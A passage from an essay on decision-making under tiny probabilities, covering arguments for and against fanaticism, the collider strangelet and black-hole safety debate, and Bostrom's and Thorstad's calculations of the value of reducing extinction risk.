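The version that Smith seems to favour might not stop the trades at all. According to *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), it sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes. Each of the devil's tickets has only two outcomes, so neither outcome would ever be ignored.

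Smith argues for a cut-off on the grounds that decision rules must allow a margin of error, because nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. So if people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore those with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, so people could then ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. People do have to approximate, but Smith's argument doesn't establish where they should stop.

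Beckstead and Thomas add that the rule's results depend on how finely one describes outcomes. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. If each way counts as a separate outcome, a person following the rule would ignore even a 50% chance of ten happy years. They therefore suggest a better version, which sets aside the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties.

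This solves the problem of description but keeps an abrupt change at the cut-off. Creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

#### Free risks of catastrophe

A cut-off also gives no weight to sufficiently unlikely catastrophes. Suppose again that the cut-off is one in a million, that declining an offer is safe, and that accepting it carries a one-in-two-million risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 4,000, but none of them count under the rule. If ignored outcomes can still break ties, a person following the rule will decline the offer when it brings no gain, but will accept it for one cent.

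This is a much stronger claim than saying that some risk is small enough to accept, because a cut-off keeps the acceptable risk the same no matter how large the loss becomes.

The rule also has trouble with combinations of acts. Suppose two acts each carry an independent risk of six in ten million. Each risk is below one in a million, so it doesn't count under the rule, but the risk from doing both is about 1.2 in a million. A person may therefore do either act for a trivial gain, but not both. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind for moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. Someone could also divide a dangerous project into steps whose individual risks are too small to count. A project with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster could become 10,000 steps with a risk of about one in ten million each.

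The natural fix is to add up the risks before applying the cut-off, but then we need to know which risks to add together. A person who adds up only the risks within one project can still avoid the rule by calling each step a separate project. If they instead add up all the risks in their life, whether they may cross a road today depends on what they did years ago.

Including the risks that exist anyway creates a different problem. Almost everyone has more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the coming year, whatever they choose. Death could then never be ignored, and even an added risk of one in a billion would count in full, so the cut-off would have no effect in most of the cases for which people want it.

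### Arguments for fanaticism

If ceilings and cut-offs both cause problems, perhaps a person should accept the last ticket. Wilkinson calls a view close to recklessness "fanaticism" and defends it for moral choices, without assuming expected value theory. One of his arguments uses a chain of trades much like the devil's. It starts with saving one life for certain, trades that for a 0.999999 probability of saving 10^10 lives, and continues in the same way. Wilkinson admits that critics may see rejecting one of these trades as only a minor drawback, so he looks for less obvious drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism.

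He also questions the intuition that makes fanaticism seem absurd. In one experiment he cites, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat 1% as zero are poor judges of small probabilities. But a person can understand exactly how small one in 5 × 10^21 is and still find the last ticket an unacceptable exchange.

Monton's reason for finding it unacceptable is that people live only once. The usual defence of expected value is that following it works out well on average over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for the devil's last ticket to win. Wilkinson grants that this seems a good reason to reject fanaticism in choices about one's own life, such as the one on the deathbed. He thinks it is a weaker reason in moral choices, because countless people make them and some of their long shots will succeed.

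That reply works only if there are a very large number of people. If all 8 billion people alive accepted the devil's last ticket, the chance that even one would survive the night would be about one in 660 billion. Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. If so, some would win, but this is a speculative basis for telling everyone on earth to accept.

#### Multiplying the stakes

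Wilkinson's next argument uses the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, this should remain true when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The person with a utility ceiling violates this principle. They prefer a 99.9% chance of 10 years to one year for certain, but when both values are multiplied by 100,000, they don't prefer a 99.9% chance of a million years to 100,000 years for certain.

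Someone who believes in a ceiling on value can reply that 100,000 years are not 100,000 times as valuable as one. Wilkinson accepts this kind of reply for money and apples, but thinks it fails for moral value itself, since each added unit of value adds the same amount. His argument is convincing only if we can measure value independently of choices between gambles, which Broome and others doubt. A cut-off satisfies the principle about scale, but it makes the ranking extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability, which Wilkinson considers just as bad.

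#### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas have an argument that applies directly to the devil's trades, although it is about creating happy lives. Suppose that a person can choose between two projects nearby. An unrelated process in a distant galaxy, which they can't affect, will create a million lives in exactly the circumstances in which project 1 succeeds:

| | 99.9% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
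| Project 1 | 9 million lives | none |
| Project 2 | none | 1 million lives |
| Distant galaxy | 1 million lives | none |
| Project 1 and galaxy | 10 million lives | none |
| Project 2 and galaxy | 1 million lives | 1 million lives |

Project 1 is obviously better than project 2, since it creates more lives and is far more likely to succeed. If the distant galaxy doesn't affect this comparison, then a 99.9% chance of 10 million lives is better than one million for certain. This is one of the devil's trades, with lives in place of years, and the same reasoning applies to the later trades. So a timid person who refuses one of them must accept that events in another galaxy can change which project is better here.

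Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that separability, the general principle behind this argument, can't be right if only the number of happy lives matters. Under separability, adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. In Russell's counterexample, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there.

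But one extra coin flip can link X and Y. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each still has the right probabilities when considered alone. Together they create exactly twice as many lives as W in every case. Two copies of W do the same, so neither pair can be better than the other.

Russell notes that separability may still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument about the devil's trades needs only those. But the usual reason for believing this restricted principle, that distant events are irrelevant, supports the unrestricted principle just as well. Since the unrestricted principle fails, it is harder to be confident in the restricted one.

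#### The ancient Indus Valley

Wilkinson's favourite argument uses events in the distant past. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, so they think a particular long shot is no better than a safe option. Suppose also that they are very uncertain how much value the people of the ancient Indus Valley enjoyed, but that learning the exact amount would not change their ranking, since nothing can change that amount now.

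Wilkinson shows that the right form of this uncertainty can make the long shot better. When the unknown value from the Indus Valley is added to both options, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost everyone accepts the principle, called stochastic dominance, that such an option is better. So the person should prefer the long shot now, even though they know that any discovery about the Indus Valley would make them stop preferring it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

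Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. The argument relies on the principle that if, whatever the answer to some question, one option would not be better than another, then it is not better now. Fanaticism implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg gamble, are better than every one of their possible payoffs. Take two such gambles, independent of each other, one with slightly better payoffs. The improved gamble is better before anyone plays. But once its result is known, it is only a finite payoff, and the other gamble, still unplayed, is better than that. So a fanatic will stop preferring the improved gamble whatever its result.

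Wilkinson's argument therefore relies on a principle that fanatics have to reject, at least in its general form. Russell shows that weaker versions of the principle can still support fanaticism if one adds other, stronger assumptions. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks all the consistent views are very strange.

#### Making long shots optional

A person might also hold that long shots are permissible but not required. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, which rules out an option only if another one dominates it. On its own, this rule requires very little. Ten years with a probability of 0.999 doesn't dominate one year for certain, because it is less likely to give at least one year.

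The principle demands more of people who care about the total value in the world, since they are very uncertain how much value there is apart from their own choice. Tarsney proves that when this uncertainty is great enough, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rivals. More uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. People would then have to take many ordinary risks that are good in expectation, but they could turn down Pascal's mugger.

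Under Tarsney's proposal, if a person may keep the first ticket when the devil offers them the last, they may also refuse at least one trade along the way, even though that trade would make their life ten times as long for a 0.1% risk. Dominance is transitive, so if each new ticket dominated the one before it, the last would dominate the first.

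## A particle collider and a tiny chance of destroying the Earth

The devil states the exact odds of every ticket, but nobody can look up the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anyone weighing such a risk against a benefit has to rely on an expert's argument about how likely it is. In 1999 physicists had to make such an argument about the destruction of the Earth.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which makes gold nuclei collide at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the planet.

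### A bound from exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions similar to those at RHIC. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei and have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But the Moon's survival doesn't rule out a disaster at RHIC, because a strangelet made in RHIC's head-on collisions could emerge almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break apart before it could slow down.

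They therefore turned to the rare collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which can also leave a strangelet almost at rest. Over ten billion years, such strangelets would gather in the gas from which stars form. They calculated that if a single RHIC collision had a chance p of making a dangerous strangelet, a star like the Sun would have a chance of about 10^16 × p of containing one. A star that turned into strange matter would look much like a supernova, and a galaxy of 25 billion stars would have about 2.5 × 10^16 × p of these explosions a year.

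Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and his co-authors assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised this rate by half, which allows at most 0.0025 extra explosions per galaxy each year. So p must be below 10^-19.

Physicists expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. For that number of collisions, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues put the probability of catastrophe over the collider's lifetime below one in 50 million in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to resemble supernovae, the most pessimistic bound is 100 times weaker.

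These figures are upper bounds, and the true probability may be far lower or zero. Jaffe and colleagues also use data on how often particles clumped together in earlier experiments to estimate the probability of making a representative dangerous strangelet at RHIC. They put it at about 2 × 10^-35, which they consider a generous overestimate. That is 10^27 times smaller than the supernova bound, but it depends on a theory of how strangelets would form, which the supernova argument was meant to avoid.

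The bound was easy to misread. If the probability of making a dangerous strangelet were 10^-19 per collision, RHIC would make one on average in 500 million years, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time would be about 63%. Dar and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that RHIC could safely run for that long.

### From a bound to expected deaths

The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out this mistake and others like it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He multiplies the supernova bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

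2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120.

So the bound guarantees only that the expected number of deaths is at most 120. Jaffe and his co-authors derived several other bounds from the survival of the Moon. The most cautious one that still sets a limit is 10^-5, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their report, they described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

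A 2 × 10^-8 risk of death is almost negligible for one person. Kent compares it to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a collider disaster would kill everyone, and he argues that expected deaths may understate how bad that is. Suppose that a gamble is never better than getting its average result for certain, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Then a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks that RHIC would clearly never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guesses that most people's limit would be below about ten deaths.

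Someone might still prefer the gamble because it will almost certainly kill nobody. But under expected utility theory, this preference requires treating the deaths of 6 billion people as less than 6 billion times as bad as one death, which is hard to defend when humanity's whole future would also be lost.

Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population to test whether the bound was reassuring on its own. That test requires asking whether the experiment would be acceptable if the true risk were as high as the bound allows. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd", and he would be right if Kent had offered the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast.

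#### Radiation standards and future generations

Kent also compares the bound with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 10^-5 a year, and to continue reducing it until it fell below 10^-6. A nuclear waste accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. If it kills five, a risk of 10^-6 a year amounts to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. An event that would kill 6 billion people causes the same number of expected deaths at a probability of just under 10^-15 a year. The supernova bound, at 2 × 10^-9 a year, is about two million times higher. Using the Board's looser limit of 10^-5 would narrow the gap only by a factor of ten.

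Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk further. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and that each lives for 100 years. Destroying the Earth would then prevent 10^17 lives, and the acceptable risk would drop to about 10^-22 a year. Kent calls this calculation crude and accepts that it is controversial. He finds some support in the Board's rule that people in the future deserve at least as much protection as people now. But that rule is about protecting people who will exist, so it doesn't settle how to count people who would never be born if the Earth were destroyed.

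### How valuable would the science have to be?

Safety standards of this kind leave out the benefits of the experiment, and Kent accepts this as a partly fair criticism. The break-even formula brings them in. When the probability of catastrophe is tiny, the benefit has to exceed roughly that probability multiplied by the loss:

| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit needed, counting 6 billion people | Benefit needed, counting 10^17 future lives |
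|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 (cautious Moon bound) | 60,000 lives | 1 trillion lives |
| 2 × 10^-8 (supernova bound) | 120 lives | 2 billion lives |
| 2 × 10^-11 (a thousand times lower) | 0.12 lives | 2 million lives |
| 2 × 10^-35 (model estimate) | about 10^-25 lives | 2 × 10^-18 lives |

If only people now alive count, and each statistical life is valued at $10 million, as it was earlier for the pills, the physics must be worth at least $1.2 billion to justify a risk as high as the supernova bound, which corresponds to 120 expected deaths. If the true probability is a thousand times lower, the expected deaths fall to 0.12 and the physics needs to be worth only $1.2 million. Both probabilities are consistent with the bound, so the bound can't be used to determine how large the benefit must be.

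The benefit is just as uncertain. A one-in-a-million chance that RHIC would contribute to a discovery that saves 120 million lives would offset 120 expected deaths. Kent allows that such a chance might not be small compared with 10^-15, but he notes that unforeseen discoveries can also do great harm. He adds that such an argument would show that the risk was worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible.

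People at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed another defence, that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year and replies that an existing danger is no reason to add an avoidable one. The break-even formula supports his reply, because a higher baseline risk slightly lowers the largest acceptable increase.

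### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent looked for ways the reasoning behind the supernova bound could fail. One assumption is that a strangelet survives collisions if it moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound varies with the inverse cube of this speed limit. If the true limit were half as high, the bound would be eight times weaker and would allow 960 expected deaths.

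Strangelets might also last long enough to start a disaster on Earth but decay in space before they became part of a star. In that case, supernovae would provide no bound on the risk. Jaffe and his co-authors concede that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone provides no fully satisfactory limit.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a general argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives a probability of catastrophe gives P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

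P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

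A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The chance of catastrophe given an error would then have to be below about seven in a million to keep the second term below 2 × 10^-8.

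"Probing the Improbable" divides possible errors into mistakes of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

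One objection is that a flawed argument could as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. Ord and his co-authors answer that when the reported probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the argument to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the overall probability is still about one in ten million.

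#### A flaw in the correction

The collider debate had already produced a real example. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom observed in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived.

This matters less for strangelets than for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. Astronomers could see if strangelets had destroyed other planets or stars, but vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light and so give no warning.

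In a new argument, Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would arise on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. They concluded that accelerators carry a risk of at most 10^-12 a year, which they called reassuringly small.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction contained a fundamental error of its own. If planets face the same yearly danger after they form, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough for intelligent life to evolve, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how common catastrophes are.

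### The physicists' reply

The physicists' main defence rested on more than the supernova bound. Jaffe and his co-authors argue that a disaster would require four things: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small strangelets must last long enough to do harm, they must be negatively charged, and collisions of heavy nuclei must be able to make them. They consider each unlikely and know of no plausible reason why either of the last two should be true. They add that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely at RHIC.

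This answers Ord's formula well as applied to the supernova argument. If that argument fails, catastrophe still requires all four conditions, so P(X | not A) may be far below one in 1,000. But the theory that makes those conditions unlikely may be wrong, and Jaffe and his co-authors admit that physicists can't yet reliably use it to predict complex phenomena.

The same questions arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about 10^31 in the visible universe. They also had several years of results from RHIC, which fit a model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. They compare making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. They expect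 strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC, and conclude that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Public concern had by then shifted to microscopic black holes, and the review's case against them has several layers:

- Such black holes should evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which physicists widely expect but have never observed directly.
- If they don't evaporate, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, because both processes depend on similar physics. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both still exist.
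- If black holes are somehow both stable and neutral, they either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each layer had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a billion. The layers are not independent, but this partly helps, because the second is more likely to hold if the first fails. Ord and his co-authors, who wrote a few months after the review appeared, praise this structure but do not think it settles the matter. They calculate that even a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the chance that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say that nobody has given a substantive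 argument for such a low figure.

The layered case seems to provide much of the support needed for thinking that a flaw in it would be unlikely to mean disaster, since most possible flaws would still leave the Earth unharmed. But 1,000 expected deaths is a very generous limit. If the limit is one expected death, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 in a million, which is much harder to establish.

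Some physicists have quoted far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety review, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk can be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10^-36, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

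John Ellis, another co-author, told an audience that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports. Both colliders have since run without destroying the Earth, but this can't show whether RHIC's risk was zero or one in 50 million. Even at the higher figure, which is the supernova bound, the Earth would have had a 99.999998% chance of surviving the collider's first ten years.

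### Deciding without a certified risk

None of this refutes the claim that some risk of catastrophe is small enough to accept. If people knew that RHIC had a 2 × 10^-35 chance of destroying the Earth, a benefit worth far less than one life would justify running it, even with 10^17 future lives at stake. But they didn't know this, and it is unclear how anyone could. If each safety argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, it would take five independent arguments to reduce the chance that all of them fail to 10^-15. Arguments about the same collider usually share theories, data and authors, so five independent ones would be hard to find.

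Expected value reasoning, however, requires only a person's best overall probability, including the chance of error, not a certified risk. Suppose two people agree that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety is 99% likely to be sound, and that the risk is negligible if it is. One thinks disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance if the case is flawed, which gives 0.06 expected deaths. The other thinks the chance is one in a million, which gives 60. They have the same evidence and follow the same rule, but they may reach opposite decisions because they disagree about a probability that neither can measure.

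Refusing to act until someone has proved the risk small enough would rule out too much. In *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), on the blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll jokes that invisible aliens might destroy the Earth if we don't turn on the LHC. Ord and his co-authors answer a similar worry about dropping a pencil by saying the possible effects cancel, as with moving a bus stop. That reply is less convincing for a collider, because physicists can describe how running it might cause a disaster but have no comparable account of how leaving it off might cause one.

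People can also learn more before they decide. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, having experts with no stake in the experiment examine the danger, and perhaps running cautious trials before the full programme. Ord and his co-authors suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show a danger, and that the two then criticise each other's work. These steps give people a chance to cancel the experiment if the danger proves real. Kent warns that they lose that chance if they treat the safety review as a way to justify a decision they have already made.

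## A future of ten thousand trillion lives

When Kent counted future generations, the collider risk he could accept fell from about 10^-15 a year to about 10^-22. Nick Bostrom has used numbers like these to argue that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than almost anything else people could do. He treats the loss as vast but finite, so a smaller benefit should still be able to justify a small enough added risk of extinction.

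Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, first estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He supposes that it contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people. If people live for about a century, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for each second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

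Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can hardly change the date of settlement by more than decades. Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and that every year would be equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value, and so would one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles the galaxies. Bostrom himself estimates that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

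This conclusion depends on counting people who don't yet exist. On a view that counts only people who are alive now or will exist anyway, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom was writing. He considers that comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. People who hold this view might also want technology to arrive quickly, because it could save them from dying of old age. In 2026 Bostrom applied this trade-off between faster technology and extinction risk to superintelligence.

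### One part in a hundred million

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the same point without any space travel. A billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life. If each person lives for 100 years, that is 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves

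10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

in expectation, or 100 million.

Bostrom called this a conservative scenario. His larger estimate is 10^52 lives, which Tarsney quotes as an example of where expected value reasoning can lead. Bostrom gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right and valued a 10^-20 reduction in risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His own figures multiply to 10^30.

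Bostrom used such numbers to argue for maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He limited it to choices made for the impartial good.

#### What ten million lives would justify

The same multiplication shows how much extra risk a benefit can justify. Suppose that a public health programme would save 10 million lives but slightly raise the risk of extinction. The break-even risk is roughly 10 million divided by the number of lives that extinction would cost:

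| Lives that count | Number | Largest acceptable increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | about one in 800 |
| A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^16 | one in a billion |
| Bostrom's larger estimate, at a 1% chance | 10^50 | one in 10^43 |

The acceptable risk is above zero in every row, as the original claim implies, but in the last two rows it is far too small to measure. In the second row, suppose the programme has a 1% chance of raising the risk of extinction by one in ten million and otherwise has no effect on it. The expected increase is one in a billion, which is enough to cancel the benefit of saving 10 million lives.

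A finite loss of this size therefore works almost like lexical priority. Under lexical priority, other goods can determine the choice only if a policy's effects on extinction risk cancel exactly. Here, the 10 million lives can determine it if the net change in that risk is less than one in a billion, which is still a very demanding condition for any large policy.

### A safer but worse future

Some benefits grow with the size of the future, and for these the acceptable risk can be much larger. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay that criticises maxipok, describes a hypothetical world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would be authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

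Maxipok favours the world government. Expected value does not. If the future without it is worth 1, declining it is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it is worth only 0.95. The essay separates the total change in value into two parts:

- **Existential impact:** the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future under the original policy. Here it is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
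- **Trajectory impact:** the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the value of the future. Here it is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05.

The sum is −0.04. As with the pills and the collider, turning down the government means accepting a risk, in this case a 1% risk of extinction, in return for a better future. The break-even risk is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the future held 10^52 lives, because a larger future raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

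This result depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. If the government lasted for 1,000 years of a billion-year future and then left no trace, the loss would equal only 50 years, or one part in 20 million of the future. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would then be worth far more.

Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many good civilisations would come close to the best possible path over time, so the differences between them would disappear. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. This example can't establish how likely such futures are, but maxipok holds only if they are very unlikely.

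### Surviving ten million centuries

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes the calculation itself. To reach 10^16 lives in Bostrom's conservative scenario, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even one in 100 million, r has to be below about two in a million.

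People who worry about extinction usually put the present risk much higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate of extinction risk at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%. If the risk is now near 20% per century, humanity would have to cut it about 100,000-fold and keep it there to have even a one-in-100-million chance of Bostrom's future.

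Bostrom's multiplication is correct if an action lowers the total risk across all ten million centuries. But people today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* therefore calculates the value of a change in this century's risk.

#### The value of one century's risk

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

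v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, this is only four times the value of one century. If humanity gets through the present century, it has gained v and still has the same expected future ahead of it, which together are worth

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Raising this century's risk by d takes away that amount with probability d, so the expected cost is dv/r. A gain of g, if it counts whether or not a catastrophe follows, is therefore worth the added risk when

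d < rg/v.

If r is 20% and the gain is worth 1% of v, the largest acceptable increase is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

The public health programme has this gain in Bostrom's scenario, because a billion people living 100 years each makes a billion lives per century, and 10 million is 1% of that. So the programme justifies an added risk of one in 500, instead of one in a billion. The value of reducing risk shrinks by the same factor of two million, so Bostrom's risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million.

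A higher baseline risk raises the largest acceptable increase in Thorstad's model, whereas it lowered that limit in the earlier formula. This is because the earlier formula held the size of the loss fixed, but in Thorstad's model the danger returns every century, so a higher risk means humanity has a shorter expected future to lose.

It also follows that people who think extinction is likely should value reducing the risk less than they might expect. Halving this century's risk is worth v/2 whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth v, the value of one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

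The formula assumes that the added risk ends with the century. But a new technology might also raise the risk in every later century. In that case, with r at 20%, the same gain justifies an increase of only about 0.04 percentage points.

#### Growth and other dangers

Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, for example because more people live in them. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the acceptable increase at a 20% risk falls from one in 500 to one in 2,500. If value grows with the square of that number, the acceptable increase is about one in 22,500. If value grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the acceptable increase is about one in 300,000.

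Growth matters much more if the risk is low, because humanity then lasts long enough to reach the more valuable centuries. If value grows by the square and the risk is 0.2% per century, the acceptable increase in risk is about one in 25 billion, which is smaller than in Bostrom's conservative scenario.

Thorstad's second criticism is that estimates are often made for one danger as if there were no others. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved.

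When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities.

### The time of perils

However, the risk may not stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a dangerous period after it learns to destroy itself, and becomes much safer if it survives. On this view, people living now have far more to lose than in the constant-risk model.

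*High risk, low reward* models this as N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by an endless safe period with a lower risk s. The safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. An increase of d in this century's risk then costs

d × {v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s}.

The first term in the brackets is what humanity stands to lose in the dangerous period. The second is the value of the safe period, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives the remaining dangerous centuries after this one. With r at 20%, a gain worth 1% of v justifies the following increases:

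| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one in 8,100 | one in 1,800 | one in 500 |
| 0.1% | one in 80,000 | one in 14,000 | one in 500 |
| 0.01% | one in 800,000 | one in 135,000 | one in 520 |

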